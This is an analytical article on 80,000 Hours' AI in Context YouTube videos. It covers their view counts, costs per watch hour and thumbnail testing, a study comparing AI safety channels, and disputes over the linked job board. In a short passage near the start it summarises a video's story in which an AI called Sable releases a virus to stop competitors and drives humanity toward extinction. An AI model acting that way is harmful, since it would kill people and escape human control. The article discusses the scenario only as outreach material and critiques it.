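The video also features people with a range of views on the book, including Bill Foster, a sitting member of the US Congress; Dean Ball, a former senior AI adviser to Donald Trump; and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The team also explains in the video where it agrees and disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, though Messinger and Floyd didn't list the disagreements in their post. Including these views partly addresses the complaint that the first video left out dissenters. It also helps viewers who don't yet trust the channel, since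 they can see that informed people disagree and don't have to rely on Floyd alone.

Messinger and Floyd also tried harder to make the next steps clear, with a new web page for people who want more context, more skills or a list of opportunities. A commenter, Daniel Friedrich, asked for suggestions beyond working in AI safety, such as where to donate or how to meet people.

The first comments under the post were mostly warm, but two viewers had trouble with the explanation. Jacob Peacock found the story compelling but thought the video might be too technical for a general audience. He asked who it was for and whether the team had tested it on viewers while writing and producing it. Simon Newstead liked the production but couldn't follow parts of the plot. He didn't understand how releasing a virus stopped Sable's competitors or why it "stopped at 10%". He also couldn't tell why Sable acted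 as it did in the section on extinction. Nobody seems to have answered either of them.

The team could fix some of this with a clearer script. But Newstead also noticed a harder problem when he said that if the point was that people won't know what the AI is doing, the video should have made that plain. The book's argument doesn't depend on any particular plan, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. A story, however, has to show a specific plan, and viewers naturally judge the argument by whether that plan makes sense. If they find the virus unconvincing, they may reject the book's conclusion even though it doesn't depend on the virus.

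## What made people watch, and what watching is worth

Messinger's team expected its first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, and the second video, about Grok, had 2.7 million. Messinger published these figures in her retrospective that month, along with costs and viewing times. The view counts in her table are dated December 2024, evidently by mistake, since the channel didn't exist then. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours was reporting more than 10 million views for the first video and more than 3 million for the second, which had also won a Webby, an award for work published online.

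A view says little about how long someone stayed, so Messinger also counts watch hours, meaning hours of viewing summed over all viewers.

| | AI 2027 video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
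| Total cost with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Messinger's cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The last figure is slightly off, because $174,000 for 419,000 hours is about $0.42 an hour. The viewing times contain a bigger inconsistency. Dividing hours by views gives a little over nine minutes per view for both videos. That roughly fits the first, since 29 per cent of 34 minutes is about ten, but a commenter on the retrospective put the average for the second at about 13.5 minutes. That would mean about 600,000 watch hours at about $0.29 each. Perhaps Messinger took the hours from an earlier date than the views.

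The costs are also rough estimates. Messinger counted about 450 staff hours for the first video and assumed the same for the second. Her totals imply that she valued each video's staff time at about $110,000, or about $245 an hour. They also leave out most of the work of starting the program. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that Messinger began in February 2025, five months before the first video came out, and 450 hours is less than three months of full-time work for one person. The table therefore shows roughly the cost of making one more video, and the program as a whole has cost more per hour watched.

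### Making and testing the videos

The first video took about nine weeks to make and the second about eleven. The team keeps a running document of topics. Before choosing one, it drafts possible titles, openings and main points, and lists arguments for and against making the video. Scripting takes three or four weeks, and Messinger calls it the biggest obstacle to making more videos. The team rents a studio and hires a professional crew for the shoot, which lasts about three days. Editing takes four and a half weeks, and one round of feedback can bring more than 200 comments.

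The team was still working on both scripts at the last minute, so it had to reshoot scenes and record extra narration. Finishing scripts earlier would save time and money, since the team wouldn't need to rent a second studio for reshoots. The Grok video also cost more because the team used a crew and studio in the San Francisco Bay Area and spent more on travel and props. Messinger was fine with most of this, though she thought some of the props were pretty unnecessary.

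Much of the work on thumbnails, the pictures people see before they click, happens after a video is out. The team launches with a few versions and makes dozens more, while YouTube shows different ones to different people and reports how each does. 80,000 Hours said in its post on thumbnails that tests run for about six hours because the results at three hours often change. At least two of the channel's three winning thumbnails probably didn't exist at launch. The team once tested pictures in paid adverts before launch, but the results didn't match how the thumbnails did later. Big text and, surprisingly, graphs work well.

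The thumbnail tests are the closest thing the team has to an experiment, since only the picture changes. The team usually changes titles separately for the same reason. But it also tries many pictures and stops a test early if one is clearly failing, so some of the winners probably won by luck. The tests also can't show whether the video changes anyone's mind.

### Why so many people watched

Messinger listed fourteen reasons for the first video's success, and called the testing of titles and thumbnails crucial. AI 2027 was a popular subject, and telling a story kept people watching. Brooks came from film and Floyd had been an actor, which helped make the video look cinematic. The cinematic look was partly luck, since the team had been aiming for something more like the news site Vox's explainers. Messinger also credited the strong opening, the emotional ending, the serious researchers the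 video cited, and Floyd, who is charming and has formed his own views on AI. Some viewers guessed that he was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect. 80,000 Hours sent its newsletter to 500,000 people, and other creators pointed their audiences to the video.

Messinger thought, though she wasn't sure, that some things mattered less: a completely satisfying plot, highly produced interviews, a regular schedule, the number of subscribers, and how much of a video people watch. She also included links from other people, which is slightly at odds with her credit to other creators. Her evidence was the Grok video, which Hank Green, a well-known YouTuber, had told his followers to watch twice so that YouTube would recommend it to everyone. She saw no noticeable effect on views, though she guessed that it brought in subscribers.

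Two videos can't show which of these reasons are right. Both had Floyd and the cinematic style, so those don't explain why one got more than three times as many views as the other, and nobody knows how either would have done without them. The subject, the emotional ending and the novelty of the channel all differed between the two, so any of them could explain the gap. To separate them, the team would have to change one thing at a time over many videos, which would take years at its present pace.

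Neither the newsletter nor sharing can directly explain most of the gap in views between the two videos. Even if everyone who received the newsletter had watched the first video, they would account for only about 6 per cent of its views. Messinger also suggested that people shared the first video more, since 4 per cent of its traffic came from outside YouTube, against 1.1 per cent for the second. If those shares apply to views, they come to about 356,000 and 30,000, a difference that covers only about a twentieth of the gap. The newsletter and sharing may still have mattered early on, if they led YouTube to recommend the video to more people. The Grok video had far fewer views even though people were more likely to click on it, watched a larger share of it and liked it more often.

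The subject is the best-supported explanation for why people watched. Messinger noted that a BBC World Service video on AI 2027 was an unusual success for the BBC, and that one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did about eight times as well as her average. Those videos had different presenters and styles, so Floyd and Brooks can't explain their success. But Messinger picked these examples after they had done well, and there may be other videos on AI 2027 that few people watched.

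### The value of a watch hour

An hour watching YouTube may do less good than an hour reading 80,000 Hours' website. Messinger thought that video viewers are less likely to be the people her organisation most wants to reach, and that they probably engage less deeply. But they are also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours another way. She thought an hour of watching could reasonably be estimated to be worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading.

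At those rates, the first video cost between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of one hour's reading. The second cost between about $1.25 and $125, using the corrected $0.42. People spent about 157,000 hours reading the website in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours. The first video was worth almost three years of that reading at the top of Messinger's range and about eleven days at the bottom.

Messinger argued that even at 1/300, the cost was towards the lower end for programs that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. She didn't give the costs of those programs, but the organisation's accounts allow a rough check. In 2024 it spent $10.38 million and counted 578,733 hours of engagement with its content, or about $18 per hour. The first video matches that cost if a watch hour is worth at least 1/157 of an average engagement hour, and the second if it is worth at least 1/43. So both videos beat the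 average at 1/30, which is about the middle of Messinger's range in proportional terms, and neither does at 1/300. The comparison also favours the videos, because the $10.38 million included spending on career advice and the job board, which the engagement hours leave out.

The low costs depend on the videos being hits. If the first video had received the 15,000 to 50,000 views the team expected, with the same average viewing time per view, it would have cost about $20 to $68 per watch hour before any discount for quality. As Messinger says, the second video makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, but two successes are still limited evidence for planning a budget.

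80,000 Hours has found before that attention can be worth less than it seems. Over two and a half years, it spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships. The results generally met or beat its expectations until an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the adverts weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It cut back on adverts and put more into content that people find without them, starting with video. Video may not disappoint in the same way, because people who choose a 34-minute video are probably more interested than people who see an advert. But the adverts' early results were good too, so high view counts don't guarantee that the videos are reaching promising users.

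### A comparison with other channels

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels on a single scale. Both are involved with Manifund, a funding platform that has backed videos on AI safety. In their newsletter, Abramovitch and Chen introduced the study as a step towards a "GiveWell for AI Safety", after the charity evaluator that publishes its estimates of how much good a donation does. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

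quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The three weights work as follows:

- **Qa** is the value of the audience. A randomly chosen person counts as 1, and people with more influence or resources count for more.
- **Qf** covers how important the message is and how well the video gets it across. If you would give up two minutes of a video for one minute of an average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber, it gets 0.5.
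- **Qm** is how far the message matches the one you want people to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

Abramovitch and Chen then divided the total by the cost of the videos, counting the creators' time and subtracting any income. Abramovitch set the weights himself after watching many of the videos and talking to Chen and others, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, partly because everyone he asked about AI safety YouTubers named Miles first.

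By this method, good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Chen said that AI in Context's result was strong even though it had spent over $100,000 on one video, while others spent $10,000 to $20,000. Michael Dickens, a commenter, reran the comparison without the quality weights. AI in Context came second of ten channels on views per dollar, and narrowly first when he combined views with viewing minutes. The study used Floyd's cost figure of $126,000. Messinger's later figure of $160,000 would lower the result by about a fifth, but the several million views the video gained that autumn would more than offset this.

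Messinger replied that the minutes of a story aren't interchangeable. She argued that a story needs a certain amount of time to tell, and that viewers may need the whole of it to remember something from it. She also said that a video half as long doesn't take half the effort. She warned against predicting the channel's future from one big success, and expected the next video to do less well, which it did. She added that the team wasn't yet focusing heavily on reaching the right audience, because it was still finding out whether it could make good videos.

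Her point about stories is a good reason not to cut a 35-minute video into seven short ones, but it also counts against the study's unit. If a viewer benefits mainly by reaching the end and remembering the point, someone who leaves after ten minutes may get much less than a third of the value. Dickens, by contrast, thought the first minute someone watches probably matters far more than the hundredth, which would mean the study overrates long videos. Abramovitch thought value rises only slightly more slowly than viewing time, since a one-minute clip rarely gets anyone to act, but nobody offered data to settle the question.

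Creators also disputed the study's inputs. Michaël Trazzi calculated that his TikTok clips produced 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with 18 in the study. Miles said the study had overstated his funding about threefold and left out most of the time people spent watching his videos. Abramovitch defended some of his choices, including counting unpaid work as a cost. AI in Context's figures are probably among the better ones because they came from Floyd, but its rank also depends on the other creators' figures.

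The most serious criticism came from a commenter called lilly, who compared measuring viewer minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Trazzi gave the example of a video by the channel Siliconversations, devoted almost entirely to getting people to email their representatives, which led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. A collaboration on a much bigger channel got far more views but led to fewer emails. The study's measure wouldn't reflect that difference unless someone built it into the weights. Emails aren't the final goal either, but they are at least an action viewers took.

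### What viewers do next

80,000 Hours wants its videos to prompt career changes, raise the status of ideas about AI risk and motivate action. As of its 2025 review, it hadn't decided how to measure any of this. In January 2026, Stien, who works at the charity evaluator ACE, asked Messinger what she was evaluating the videos for. Stien said some funders in animal welfare, too, want more documentaries without clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals.

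Messinger replied that Stien was basically right. The team had no "end metric", so it didn't know how much impact it was having, and she hoped to have more clarity within a quarter or two. She doesn't appear to have published a measure since. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* on late 2025 reports views for the Grok video, while for the job board it reports about 181 placements that the organisation newly discovered by surveying employers.

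We don't know what share of views lead someone into useful work on AI risk, and that number could change the whole assessment. If it were one in 100,000, the first video would have produced about 89 such people by December 2025, at about $1,800 each; if it were one in five million, one or two people, at about $90,000 each. Surveys could narrow this range. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, has surveyed people about its own media work and some YouTube videos. Its founder reported that on average 22 per cent of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. Changing their minds isn't the same as changing careers, and people in a survey may pay more attention than someone browsing YouTube, but this figure is closer to what Messinger wants to know than a view count.

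The first video's links also caused an argument, because they led to careers advice and from there to 80,000 Hours' job board. Geoffrey, a commenter on the launch post, objected that the board advertised dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, some of them in lobbying or in making AI more powerful. He thought even the safety jobs served mainly to make the companies look responsible. His objection is somewhat persuasive because the video tells viewers that companies shouldn't build superhuman AI until they can make it safe.

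Conor Barnes, who works on the job board, answered that 80,000 Hours doesn't post jobs advancing AI capabilities at the leading companies. He said it posts jobs it thinks can contribute to safety, and he asked people to report any that were safety jobs in name only. He added that it wouldn't post a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less damage than someone else. Geoffrey replied that this assumes people can eventually make superintelligence safe, which he saw no serious reason to believe. If Geoffrey is right, safety work inside these companies mostly gives people false confidence, but keeping careful people out of the companies could make things worse if he is wrong.

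Another commenter, an academic who had written a report with OpenAI staff, raised an objection that doesn't assume safety is impossible. Soon after the launch, the commenter found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while 80,000 Hours' article on whether to work at such companies was much harder to find. They thought that people can do good there but need skill and some experience, and that many viewers would have neither. They suggested labelling these jobs or directing people to the article first.

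Barnes's answer doesn't deal with this very well. He said 80,000 Hours might post a job in which the average recruit would do harm, if the job board's users would do good in it because they typically know EA's ideas. He couldn't think of an example. But the team made the video for people outside EA, so its viewers are less likely to know those ideas. The academic's suggestions would take little effort and would still let experienced people find the jobs.

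In her retrospective, Messinger said the team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but wasn't sure what. The team later said it could have made the next steps clearer. For the third video, it built a web page where newcomers can start by learning more before looking at jobs. The page could also give the team a first measure of what viewers do, since it can count how many people choose each option.
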